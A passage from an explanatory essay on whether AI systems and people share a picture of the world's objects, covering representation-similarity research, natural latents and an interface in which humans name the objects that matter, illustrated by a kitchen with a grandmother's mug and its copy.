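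Agreement about which pictures are similar is much weaker than agreement about which objects they contain. When a network represents each picture with a single vector, a comparison can show that two networks both place a kitchen with two mugs near a café, but not whether either network represents the mugs separately. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested images and text, and have hardly explored models that predict the effects of actions. Those models might give better evidence, because actions show which things can move independently.

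*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) also predicts that if improvements in networks bring them closer to the structure of the world, and brains reflect that structure too, then better networks should match brain activity more closely. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even similar internal structures don't show that two systems represent the same thing. Suppose that part of a network responds to both the original mug and the copy. It might represent the grandmother's mug, in which case its response to the copy is a mistake, or any mug that looks like hers, in which case both responses are correct. To decide, we would have to look at how the network uses the response. Ross describes a similar warning from the AI researcher Brian Cantwell Smith, who thought that designers too easily assume a system uses a state to represent an object because they themselves can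 interpret the state that way.

### Building a translation instead

*Constituting What Counts* proposes that designers stop expecting a machine to learn the right ontology. People and machines each form their own picture of the world from their own position, and these pictures don't automatically match. The paper therefore recommends an interface in which people decide which lasting things there are, such as mugs and people, and the machine works out what is happening to them, such as pouring or falling. This division is meant to make the machine accountable to what people care about. The paper does not claim that machines can't find objects themselves.

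In the kitchen, the woman would tell the machine that her grandmother's mug and the copy are separate objects, and the machine would watch for either one sliding towards the edge. This would help most where natural latents give no guarantee, since the woman can supply the missing bit. The machine could also use whatever internal variables predict best. A machine that represented incars could still open the garage door if the interface specified that its owner cared about the car.

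But an interface has to connect the woman's words to part of the machine's model, and this is easiest when the model already contains the information she is talking about. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point that agents who want to communicate can use words for natural latents, but still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to, because an interface has less to translate when the two models have more in common.

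People never list everything they care about, which is the harder problem. The woman may not mention her grandmother's mug until someone is about to throw it away. A machine that waited for her to define each object would not represent the mug until then. One that already represented the two mugs separately could at least check with her before either was thrown away.
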